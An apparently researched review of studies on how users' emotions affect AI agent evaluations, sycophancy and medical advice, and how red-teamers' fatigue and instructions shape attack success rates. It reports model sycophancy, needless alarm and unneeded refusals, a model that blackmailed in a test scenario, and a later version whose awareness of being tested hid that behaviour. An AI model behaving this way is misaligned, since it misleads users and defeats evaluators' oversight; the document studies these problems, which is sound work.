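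The obedience score does not measure realism. A simulated user that follows every instruction may score perfectly and still be nothing like an irritable customer, who would probably not follow them all. Jain and Sandhu make the same point and treat obedience and realism as separate requirements.

### Frustration decided in advance

Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new agent calms people down, and tells a simulator to play a user who ends up frustrated. Researchers commonly train such simulators on old conversations between people and an agent. A language model reads each conversation to the end and labels the user, and the simulator learns to write the messages of a user with a given label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show that training this way makes the test unsound, however well the simulator writes.

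The label is flawed because it depends on what the old agent did later in the conversation. The paper's example is an agent that recommends products. The old agent recommended a good item half the time and a poor one the other half. Customers bought the good item in 80% of cases and the poor one in 20%, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on these labels makes half its customers buyers before the agent has recommended anything. If a new agent always recommends the good item, 80% of real customers would buy it, but the simulated rate stays at 50%, so the test shows no improvement.

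For this one recommendation, the simulator makes purchases less frequent by a factor of

probability of a purchase before the recommendation ÷ probability after it = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625.

A longer conversation has one such factor for each of the agent's replies, and the factors multiply, so small errors can build up. Similarly, if the old agent's unhelpful replies made people angry, the label "ends up frustrated" carries the effect of those replies into conversations with an agent that never gives unhelpful replies.

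Tennenholtz and colleagues propose that testers specify only what is true of a user at the start of the conversation, which means a starting mood and a profile of how the user reacts, for example that repeated misunderstandings quickly make them impatient. Before each message, the simulator updates the user's state from the conversation so far, then writes a message that fits it. The researchers compared the two methods in 500 simulated conversations with each of four shopping assistants. The table shows the share of conversations in which the user became frustrated.

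| Assistant's style | People | Simulator told "ends up frustrated" | Ordinary patience | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Extremely brief | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the label, roughly three-quarters of users became frustrated whichever assistant they used, including the sympathetic one. With low patience instead, the dry expert frustrated almost four times as many users as the sympathetic listener. Frustration caused by the assistant is a mediator, so fixing it in advance removes part of the difference the test should measure.

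For all four assistants, the figures for simulated users with ordinary patience are close to those for people, but slightly higher. The last column has no human figures to compare with, because the study had no separate group of impatient people. The low-patience profile also specified that wordiness would annoy the user, which partly explains the dry expert's poor result. The extremely brief assistant's result is more informative, because its replies had no long passages to annoy the user. To show that 38.6% is realistic, researchers would need to test the same assistant with people who lose patience easily.

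A simulator can also get users' mood wrong when paired with an assistant unlike those in its training data. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with others. With one whose replies were extremely brief, the conventional simulator expressed negative feelings 26.8% of the time, compared with 11.9% for people. A version that updated the user's state at every message and was also given the assistant's instructions did so 12.2% of the time.

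In the experiments on impatience, the researchers set the strength of the steered customers' impatience beforehand, which avoids the error of choosing users by how their conversations ended. But they aimed to keep the customers impatient throughout, which leaves little room for a good agent to calm them.

### A grudge against the previous agent

Annoyance with one agent can also affect the test of another. Some developers take a real person's session with one agent, have a language model write a profile of that person, and use the profile to simulate the same person working with a different agent. If the first agent did bad work, the person will have complained a lot. The profile may then describe someone distrustful who always demands corrections, so that the simulated user distrusts the second agent because of the first agent's bad work.

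Zhou, Hsu and colleagues noticed that users in their own simulations kept asking for corrections even when the new agent had met their requirements. To measure the damage, they gave some profiles this problem on purpose and compared the results with those from unaltered profiles (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, November 2026). With the altered profiles, agreement with a reference ranking of the agents fell by 0.06 on Kendall's tau, a scale on which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11).

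The researchers used nine agents in their main comparison of simulators. In a ranking of that size, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 2 ÷ 36, or about 0.06, so the grudge lowered tau by about as much as one swap. That effect is modest unless a customer is choosing between the two swapped agents. The researchers planted the grudge themselves, so the experiment shows how a grudge can affect a ranking but not how often profiles contain one.

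Unaltered simulators sometimes erred in the other direction, by being too lenient. One real user asked for a package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. In the simulated repeats, one agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text for the user to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

Existing checks on simulators can miss faults like these. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault, including grudges, favouritism towards one agent and approval of broken work. The behavioural part of the earlier 0-to-100 index detected none of them. It compares average rates of words and phrases, so it can miss a user who approves bad work but is as polite as usual. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had also tested the index only on customer service, while these users were making apps, games and documents.

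One of the new study's measures compares how often users react negatively after an agent's error with how often they do so otherwise. This comes closer to measuring justified annoyance than counting emotional words does. But in about nine out of ten samples, simulated users with a planted grudge scored as more lifelike on this measure than unaltered ones. Other measures in the same set, such as the mix of bug reports, requests and approvals, did detect the grudge.

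A close overall resemblance to people does not guarantee a good ranking of agents either. Of six simulators, the one based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users' overall behaviour best. It put about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did (tau = 0.44). A simulator based on GPT-5-mini resembled people less but ordered about 30 pairs correctly.

### Paid participants as customers

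The human data in these comparisons also has limits. The people in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues were paid online workers from the United States pretending to want a refund or a flight, so they had nothing to lose if a conversation failed. This might have made them more patient than real customers, or less patient if they wanted to finish quickly and move on to other paid work. Their many three-word messages could reflect hurry as easily as irritation.

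The researchers also used a language model to filter the conversations, keeping only those in which it judged that the participant had played the role with reasonable effort and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. Filtering out careless work is sensible, but it may also remove the people who were most tired, bored or annoyed, which would leave a group with steadier moods than the original participants.

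Success in these tests also differs from satisfaction. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found that scoring τ-bench conversations with a separate program after they ended could inflate the success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%, because the benchmark had by then overwritten the agent's results with the correct ones.

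Role-play gives every agent the same customers, but their annoyance may be mild or feigned. Sessions in which people pursue their own goals avoid this problem. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used 351 such sessions, from 348 people writing in 23 languages. Any complaints were about work they actually wanted done. These sessions were less controlled, because each person brought a different task and no single correct outcome existed for a program to check. Annoyance in real sessions is genuine, but it is hard to separate from the task and the agent that provoked it.

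## Does a user's emotion change a model's safety behaviour?

In many safety tests, the right reply can depend on the user's mood, unlike the right decision about a refund. Someone who asks about a medicine and mentions that they can't stop crying may need a different reply from a calm person who asks the same question, so a difference between the two replies is not necessarily an error.

Emotion may also have more influence here than on exam questions, where frontier models scored almost the same after praise as after threats. In a mathematics problem, a wrong number is plainly an error, however comforting the answer. A question about a symptom, a quarrel or a strange belief allows many replies, and some of the kindest-sounding ones are false. That leaves more room for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

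### One question, two moods

Suppose two people with back pain take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" The other writes, "I'm terrified of getting this wrong. Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Both need to know that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and both should ask a doctor or pharmacist about a safer painkiller.

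| What only the anxious user's answer does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the worry and uses plainer words | Proper adaptation |
| Says that a few tablets will do no harm | Failure: false reassurance |
| Leaves out the bleeding risk to avoid causing alarm | Failure: missing fact |
| Sends the user to hospital, though they mention no symptoms | Failure: over-caution |
| Declines to discuss medicines | Failure: unnecessary refusal |
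| Asks whether the user has already taken any | Proper, and probably a gap in the calm user's answer |

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six models' advice on quitting smoking, calls the rule behind these verdicts a "factual floor". If the medical guidance is the same for two users, they should get the same medical facts, though the model may reassure one of them more. The audit suggests that models can follow this rule. With an added prompt, the gap between how often a model mentioned prescription medicines to teenagers and to adults shrank to 10 points or less in all six models, while tone and structure still varied.

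The rule applies only where the correct guidance is the same. If the frightened user adds that they took four tablets this morning and their gums are bleeding, urgent advice is correct because of the bleeding, not the fear. A hint at suicide is also new information, not just a sadder tone.

Scorers should check each answer against the facts before comparing the two, because a model that tells both users to take ibuprofen is consistent even if the advice is unsafe. They should also decide beforehand whether a message calls for comfort, or they may approve whatever the model did. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) gives annotators a scheme for deciding this from the patient's question.

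### Dramatic patients and advice to stay at home

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether emotional wording changes the medical advice that models give. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite messages from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. One version used uncertain language to imitate patients with health anxiety, and another used "colourful" language to imitate patients who dramatise. Four models that are now old answered each message, and the researchers recorded whether the models advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician or using other medical resources.

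The table shows results for the advice on managing at home, in percentage points above the variation the researchers saw when they repeated the original question.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
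| Extra blank spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Most of the effect of uncertain language may come from the rewriting rather than the anxiety. Llama-3-8B also removed the references to gender, so that row roughly shows the effect of its rewriting without added emotion. Compared with that row, uncertain language changed the advice only 2.4 points more often and led to slightly fewer wrong switches to home care. Colourful language changed the advice 5.5 points more often and led to 2.6 points more wrong switches. The margins are wide (12.9 plus or minus 4.7 for colourful language), so the extra harm from colourful language is plausible but not firmly established.

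The errors in the last column are the more dangerous kind because they leave patients with too little care. An overall accuracy score would not have revealed them, since Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in total accuracy on these messages. Their measurements also have weaknesses. The same small model rewrote the messages and classified the answers, and clinicians' verdicts were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. The study also tested simulated conversations, but not with uncertain or colourful wording.

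Doctors also adapt to patients, so they are a useful comparison for models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that when the clinical content was the same, language style changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. It also warns that some rewritten forms may hide or play down clinical information. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness themselves. To guard against lost information, it checks that each retelling preserves the facts.

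### Warm models and sad users

Sadness can also change how much two models differ. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first posted in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations to be caring while keeping the content, then trained each model on the result. The warm and original versions answered 1,625 questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some conditions, the researchers added a sentence to the question expressing an emotion, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In others, they added a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

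Warm models had an error rate 7.4 points higher than the original models on plain questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. A panel of sad testers would therefore find a gap about 4.5 points larger than a neutral panel would.

The evidence that emotion makes warm models more sycophantic is weaker. When a message contained a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When it also contained an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points, only about one point more. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the 12.1 with the gap on questions containing neither, which they put at 6.8 points in this analysis. That comparison combines the effect of the emotion with the much larger effect of the belief.

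Two groups disagree about whether warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Depending on the condition, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the training material was not harmful in itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three other models on 15,870 similar conversations, including a version with unaltered replies. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 9 points on a test of common misconceptions whether the replies were warm or unaltered. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

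The two controls are not equivalent, because one used rewritten replies and the other used original ones, with about ten times as many conversations. Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth does lower performance. When they used training data that matched the tests, models trained to be warm everywhere scored lower on an honesty test than models trained to use a tone suited to the task (27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek). Without any training, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0% when it was prompted to be warm. It scored highest on trivia when prompted to be warm only with emotional content, so the loss seems avoidable.

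This dispute is mainly about the average loss. Mismatched training data would not obviously make a model worse with sad users than with angry ones, so the result for sadness still needs an explanation.

### Distress or a request for agreement?

An upset person often wants something, such as comfort, permission or agreement. Experiments that separate the feeling from the request suggest that the request has the larger effect on a model's safety behaviour.

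In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same situations with different opening lines. In one task, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement based on an unsupported assumption, for example that someone wants "another reason to lecture me". In another, it judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For every post used, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The table shows how each opening line changed the rate of siding with the user, in a check on a subset of the items.

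| Opening or added instruction | Unsupported statements | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 points | +15.3 points |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| Asks for an independent judgement | −19.6 | −4.2 |

With two other wordings for each line, reassurance-seeking still had effects of 19.8 and 14.2 points. Distress had effects of 1.4 and 6.1 points, so its effect on the unsupported statements is probably close to zero. A tester who types "tell me I'm right" may therefore change the verdict more than one who types "this has been really painful". Real distress probably makes people ask for reassurance more often, so a test that adds only the distress probably understates its effect.

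Huang and colleagues also scored free-form advice, using GPT-4 as the judge. Empathy didn't count as sycophancy unless the reply also endorsed the user's view. The judge agreed with human annotators on 86.4% of the cases the annotators considered clear. The most common disagreements involved replies that expressed empathy without clearly endorsing the user, or that mixed partial approval with later qualifications, so the scoring is least reliable when it has to distinguish empathy from endorsement.

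The same pattern appears in newer models. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for a child, an elderly parent or an animal. They kept the facts about the patient fixed and varied the carer's style, the treatment the carer wanted, or both. In one of the five styles, emotional pressure, the carer expresses fear, guilt or distress. Conversations lasted up to five turns, and a language model judged when the advice became inappropriate.

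Compared with a neutral conversation, the carer's style alone raised the share of cases that switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking for a worse treatment raised it by 10.0 to 51.1 points. The style figures are averages over all five styles, so they don't isolate the effect of emotion. But when carers also asked for the worse treatment, appeals to practical difficulties led to more switching in every model than emotional pressure or any other style. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these appeals raised the switching rate from 33.9% to 65.2%.

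Some of the small effect of style may be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues counted only cases where the model first answered the neutral question appropriately, so the neutral conversations start with no failures. Each conversation with a style starts with a fresh answer, which could be bad for reasons unrelated to style. Asking the neutral question a second time would show how much of the effect this explains. Starting from known good answers is still sensible, because it avoids mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly counts agreement with a false claim only when the model answers a neutral prompt correctly.

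Tests that stop after one reply would miss most of these failures. When the carer wanted a worse treatment and had no particular style, Claude Sonnet 5 had switched to that treatment in 7.1% of cases by its first reply, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn. A tester's persistence may therefore matter more than how upset they sound.

### Crises, needless alarm and refusals

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an assistant that gave simulated users mental-health support over repeated sessions. The assistant timed its advice slightly better for users who wrote in an upset style than for wordy ones, a difference of 0.032 in the study's alignment rate. The users' emotional tone, which the study treats separately from writing style, had no significant effect on the measured rates.

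The content of the advice was a bigger problem. On average, 68.9% of a user's sessions included at least one action that clinicians recommend after a crisis or a later reference to one, and only 1.8% included an unproductive action. The assistant's most common omissions were following up and suggesting a recovery plan. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that covered only harmful statements.

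Over-caution is hard to detect if a model refers nearly everyone to a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) studied mental-health advice from 41 models and found that 95% of the answers to patients and carers recommended consulting a professional. A user's anxiety could raise that figure by at most five percentage points, however much it changed the rest of the answer. The figure was 66% when a clinician described the same cases, so the models can vary this advice. A more sensitive test would score how urgent the referral is and whether the facts justify it.

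Needless alarm is also harmful. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used language models, one participant wanted advice for care at home, "but it kept telling me to see a doctor right away". Another complained that the model made their condition sound serious. Such answers can make a calm user anxious, and if the user's next message shows that anxiety, it is a mediator between the model's earlier answer and its next one.

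There is little evidence on refusals, and most of it concerns how models were trained rather than how users feel. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm refused openly harmful requests at rates similar to the original models. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, three models gave safe responses to 79% to 89% of safety questions after training on warm replies, compared with 84% to 89% after training on unaltered replies. Neither comparison was between emotional and calm users. Ibrahim and colleagues also left refusals out of most of their error rates, so those rates would not show whether models refused sad users more often.

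Llama2-70B often refused very rude prompts, which is still the clearest sign that hostility can cause needless refusals. A proper test needs calm and emotional versions of both harmless and harmful requests. If it used only harmful requests, a model that refuses every upset user would look safe.

### From training data to emotion vectors

One proposed explanation is that developers train models partly on people's choices between replies, and people may choose comforting ones. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that such training teaches models to confuse support with endorsement. It cites reports of users who expressed fear or uncertainty about a growing delusion while a chatbot kept affirming it. These reports make the argument plausible but don't show that people's choices caused the behaviour. The experiments on warmth come closer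 to showing a cause, because they changed the training and measured the result. But they used warm replies that GPT-4o wrote on instruction, not replies that raters had chosen over more accurate ones.

The strongest causal evidence concerns a model's internal activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then used the model's activations on those stories to compute a vector for each emotion, similar to the one that made simulated customers impatient. Changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain changed how active the vectors were, which shows that they respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. The researchers stress that these findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

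They then strengthened or weakened these vectors while the model answered sycophancy tests from its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. In these tests, users make very unlikely claims, and a good reply disagrees without being harsh. Strengthening the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

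One user in these experiments was scared because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Normally the model suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "calm" weakened, it told the user they were having a breakdown and had to see a psychiatrist at once. The user's message was the same each time, so the changes inside the model caused both the false reassurance and the alarm.

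This does not establish that a user's emotion has the same effect. Some evidence suggests that a user's emotion can activate the "loving" vector, since 12 emotional messages, on subjects from a baby's first steps to a dog's death, all activated it just before the model replied. But in the painting example, researchers strengthened the vector by a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, and a sad message may cause a smaller change. The model also represents the other speaker's emotion largely separately from the current speaker's, so a frightened user need not get a frightened reply. To test whether a user's emotion changes sycophancy through this vector, researchers could send sad and calm versions of one message, cancel the extra "loving" activation that the sad one causes, and see whether the difference in sycophancy disappears.

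Sonnet 4.5 also shows that training can make a model less comforting. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it a message from a user who had cut off most people and preferred talking to the AI. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the model began its reply by saying it was honoured by the user's trust. Afterwards, it began by saying it was concerned. The example doesn't refute the argument about comforting answers, because that training can involve much more than people's choices between replies, but it does show that training doesn't always make a model more comforting.

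Scripted emotional messages might also affect safety scores by revealing that a conversation is a test, since few people mention their sadness when asking a trivia question. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to study blackmail, because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in that scenario. If scripted sadness has a similar effect, models would look safer in tests than they are with people who are really upset, and the error could differ between models.

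This is still a conjecture, because the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 may differ in other ways and the blackmail experiment did not vary a user's emotion. Researchers could test it by comparing scripted messages with messages that people wrote while upset, keeping the facts the same. They would record how often the model's reasoning mentions a test.

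## Do red-teamers' fatigue and instructions change what they find?

Red-teamers have much more freedom than the scripted users in most experiments on emotion. They usually decide how to rephrase a request after a refusal and when to give up, and some also judge whether they succeeded. Fatigue and the instructions they receive could affect all of these decisions. Several studies describe strain among red-teamers, but no published study appears to relate their fatigue to how often they succeed. The evidence that instructions matter is stronger, though it comes from automated attackers.

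### What an attack success rate counts

To produce an attack success rate, organisers decide what counts as bad behaviour, set or suggest goals, and give the attackers instructions and usually a time limit. A person or a program then judges the model's replies. Exercises differ in what they count as an attempt.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues asked people from less prestigious South Korean universities to draw out a chatbot's stereotypes about people like them. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents data for training models to prioritize instructions by their source, and includes a test in which paid workers attacked the models.

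| Exercise | Attackers | What counts as one try | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | A conversation, usually of one to four turns | About 35%, by the attackers' own ratings |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 members of the stereotyped group | A conversation, averaging 6.7 turns | 63%, by the attackers' own ratings |
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 remote workers | A task, with repeated attempts | 36.2% against GPT-5-Mini |

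The rates of 35% and 36.2% measure different things: one is the chance of success in a short conversation, and the other is the chance of success on a task, however many attempts the worker made. Ganguli and colleagues also showed attackers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to find a bad reply.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, and how the results of repeated attempts are combined. Comparing rates that differ in any of these is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Each rate must also estimate its quantity accurately, which it won't if the judge makes different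 mistakes on different models. For human red-teamers, the conditions presumably include how long they work and how easily they give up.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a method with 392 tries and 31% for one with a single try. When they reran part of that work, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most of the model's settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more varied.

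By the same arithmetic, a comparison between models can depend on how persistent the attackers are. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of complying with any harmful request each time someone tries it, while model B always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest. Attackers who try each request once will succeed on about 10% of requests with either model. If they try each request 20 times, they will succeed on about 88% of requests with model A, assuming the tries are independent, but still only 10% with model B.

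Persistence can also make up for a lack of skill. Chouldechova and colleagues gave an old model, Llama 2, 160 plain requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one reply that counted as a success. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Many of the requests weren't really harmful, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. A tired red-teamer who settles for easy goals could likewise raise the success rate without finding anything dangerous.

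Red-teamers' persistence may also depend on the model they are attacking. In *IH-Challenge*, workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a version trained on the new data, and 7.1% when a separate program also checked that version's output. They made more attempts per task against the two better-protected systems, which the researchers took as a sign of greater effort. But if people stop once they succeed, they will make more attempts when success is rarer, even if they are no more determined. For example, if everyone stopped after a success or after five failures, they would average 4.2 attempts at a 36.2% success rate and 4.8 at 11.7%. The better-protected systems did better despite facing more attempts, so a lack of persistence can't explain their advantage.

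Red-teamers often aim to find a previously unknown weakness rather than measure a rate, and a single example is enough. Fatigue would then matter if it caused them to miss a weakness, even if it barely changed the average.

### Strain among red-teamers

The 20 participants in the study by Kim and colleagues made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes. Afterwards they rated their effort at 8.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, the mental demand at 7.0 and their frustration at 5.75. Distress and unpleasant feelings rose clearly over the session, while pleasant feelings stayed about the same. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions.

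These figures describe strain but don't show that it changed the results. The participants rated their workload only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether attempts got worse as people grew tired. Much of the distress may have come from reading insults about their own group. Frustration correlated with the rise in unpleasant feelings (0.54), but both measure how people felt, not how well they attacked. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short, so it may reveal little about someone at the end of a full working day.

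The participants' state could have affected the scoring, because they judged their own attempts. They rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. The participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group during the session, which might have made them quicker to call a doubtful reply harmful or helped them notice real stereotypes that others would miss. The study did not test whether judgements shifted, and it can't distinguish these possibilities.

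Professional red-teamers describe strain over longer periods. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One said that repeatedly labelling harmful material was mentally exhausting. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so people relied on colleagues or put up with the stress.

The interviews also suggest that pressure from managers can weaken attacks, regardless of fatigue. One red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, their boss hinted that the team defending the system should win. Another said that leaders had ordered a halt to a successful attack. A red team that eases off to please a manager will make a model look safer, and an outsider could easily blame the weak attacks on tiredness or a lack of ideas. Ren and colleagues didn't measure success rates, so they can't show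 how much this pressure matters.

Most other work on red-teamers' well-being consists of arguments or evidence from related jobs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that little empirical research existed on the psychological impact of red-teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers have unmet mental health needs, drawing parallels with actors, mental health professionals and conflict photographers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured the mental health of content moderators, who also see disturbing material, and suggests that red-teamers need similar protection.

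Not all red-teamers feel this strain. Ganguli and colleagues reported that their attackers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. They did a more detailed survey of the reviewers who read and rated finished attacks. On a scale from 0 to 4, these reviewers averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But the survey was optional and produced only 49 responses from 15 people, and reviewers who disliked the work may have been less likely to respond.

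### Differences between attackers

Red-teamers differ greatly in both output and skill. In the exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a public contest in which 72 players, roughly a third of the total, solved all 11 challenges, while many others solved very few. Players can score low because they lose interest as well as because they lack skill.

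When a small group makes most of the attacks, their habits and working conditions strongly affect the results. Most of the crowdworkers were paid for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some submitted many attacks with little thought by reusing one sentence with a few words changed. A bored worker might do the same, so the number of attacks can stay high long after the attackers have stopped trying.

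The differences in skill did not distort the comparison between models much. Ganguli and colleagues assigned people to models at random without telling them which model they had. The main results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each person's average skill and how harmful their intentions were.

Neither step fully accounts for changes in the same person over time. The exercise compared four kinds of model, and two of them relied on a scoring program trained on attacks against one of the others, so some of those attacks must have come first. Anyone who took part in both stages had more practice by the time they attacked the later models, and perhaps less enthusiasm. The adjustment gave each person one fixed level of skill, so it could not correct for either change.

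The largest versions of both later models were relatively hard to attack, according to the program's scores. Practice can't explain this, because it should have made these models look less safe. Boredom could explain part of it. Ganguli and colleagues don't report success rates by how long each person had been working, but comparing repeated attacks by the same people could show whether their success rates changed over time.

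The choice of judge affected their conclusions more clearly. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend in success with model size, while the scoring program's results showed that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Three reviewers also rated 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with one another and the attackers was limited. Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 for ratings on a five-point scale and 0.49 for yes-or-no ratings. Raters' moods could have contributed substantially to this disagreement, but the figures don't show that mood caused any of it.

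### Changing only the instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some never defined harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks, and rewards included fixed pay and prize money.

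The researchers then tested how much instructions matter when nothing else about the attacker changes. They took five real sets of instructions written for human red-teamers and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and another model judged whether they had succeeded.

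| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the behaviour to look for | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Detail about the target harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. Long ones had the highest raw rate, but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for other features. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, long ones provide useful context, and medium-length ones restrict the attacker without helping it enough. Examples may give the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition of harm may trigger the attacker's safety training. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

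The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers deliberately varied these. Length, examples and definitions differed mostly because the five original instructions differed. If the instructions with examples were also better in some other way, the whole difference would appear in the table as an effect of the examples. The main analysis adjusts for differences between the five originals, but five is too few to estimate those differences well. It also treats the roughly 460 attacks from each of the 45 versions as independent, so its p-values are probably too small, as in the studies of tone that treated repeated runs as new questions.

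Instructions can also change how far apart two models appear. For harms to people's autonomy, attacks written with the least detailed instructions succeeded 26.6% of the time against Mistral-Small and 23.8% against the older Mistral-7B-v0.1. With the most detailed instructions, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%, so the gap grew from about three points to 12. The exact change is uncertain because these are two results picked from many, each based on at most 500 attacks. But laboratories that gave their red-teamers different instructions could easily disagree about how much safer one model is than another.

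Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, while a typical change of target model multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five main target models. They found the same main patterns when the attacker or the target was a frontier model.

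This is good evidence that human choices influence even automated red-teaming, since people wrote the original instructions and chose which harms to investigate. It is not evidence about mood or fatigue, because the attacker was a program and the experiment did not vary the feelings of the people who wrote the instructions. Human red-teamers may also respond differently to instructions. A tired person might skim a long set and miss the examples that helped the program. Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them. They also cite a 2007 psychology paper by Friedman, Förster and Denzler, which reports that mood and the framing of a task interact in creative work. Red-teaming requires creativity, so a similar interaction is plausible.

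### Fatigue against practice

Fatigue could make a model look safer than it is. A tired red-teamer may have fewer new ideas, give up sooner or overlook a harmful passage in a long reply. Practice should have the opposite effect as people learn what works. Frustration could have either effect, since some people quit after a series of refusals and others try harder, especially if there is a bounty.

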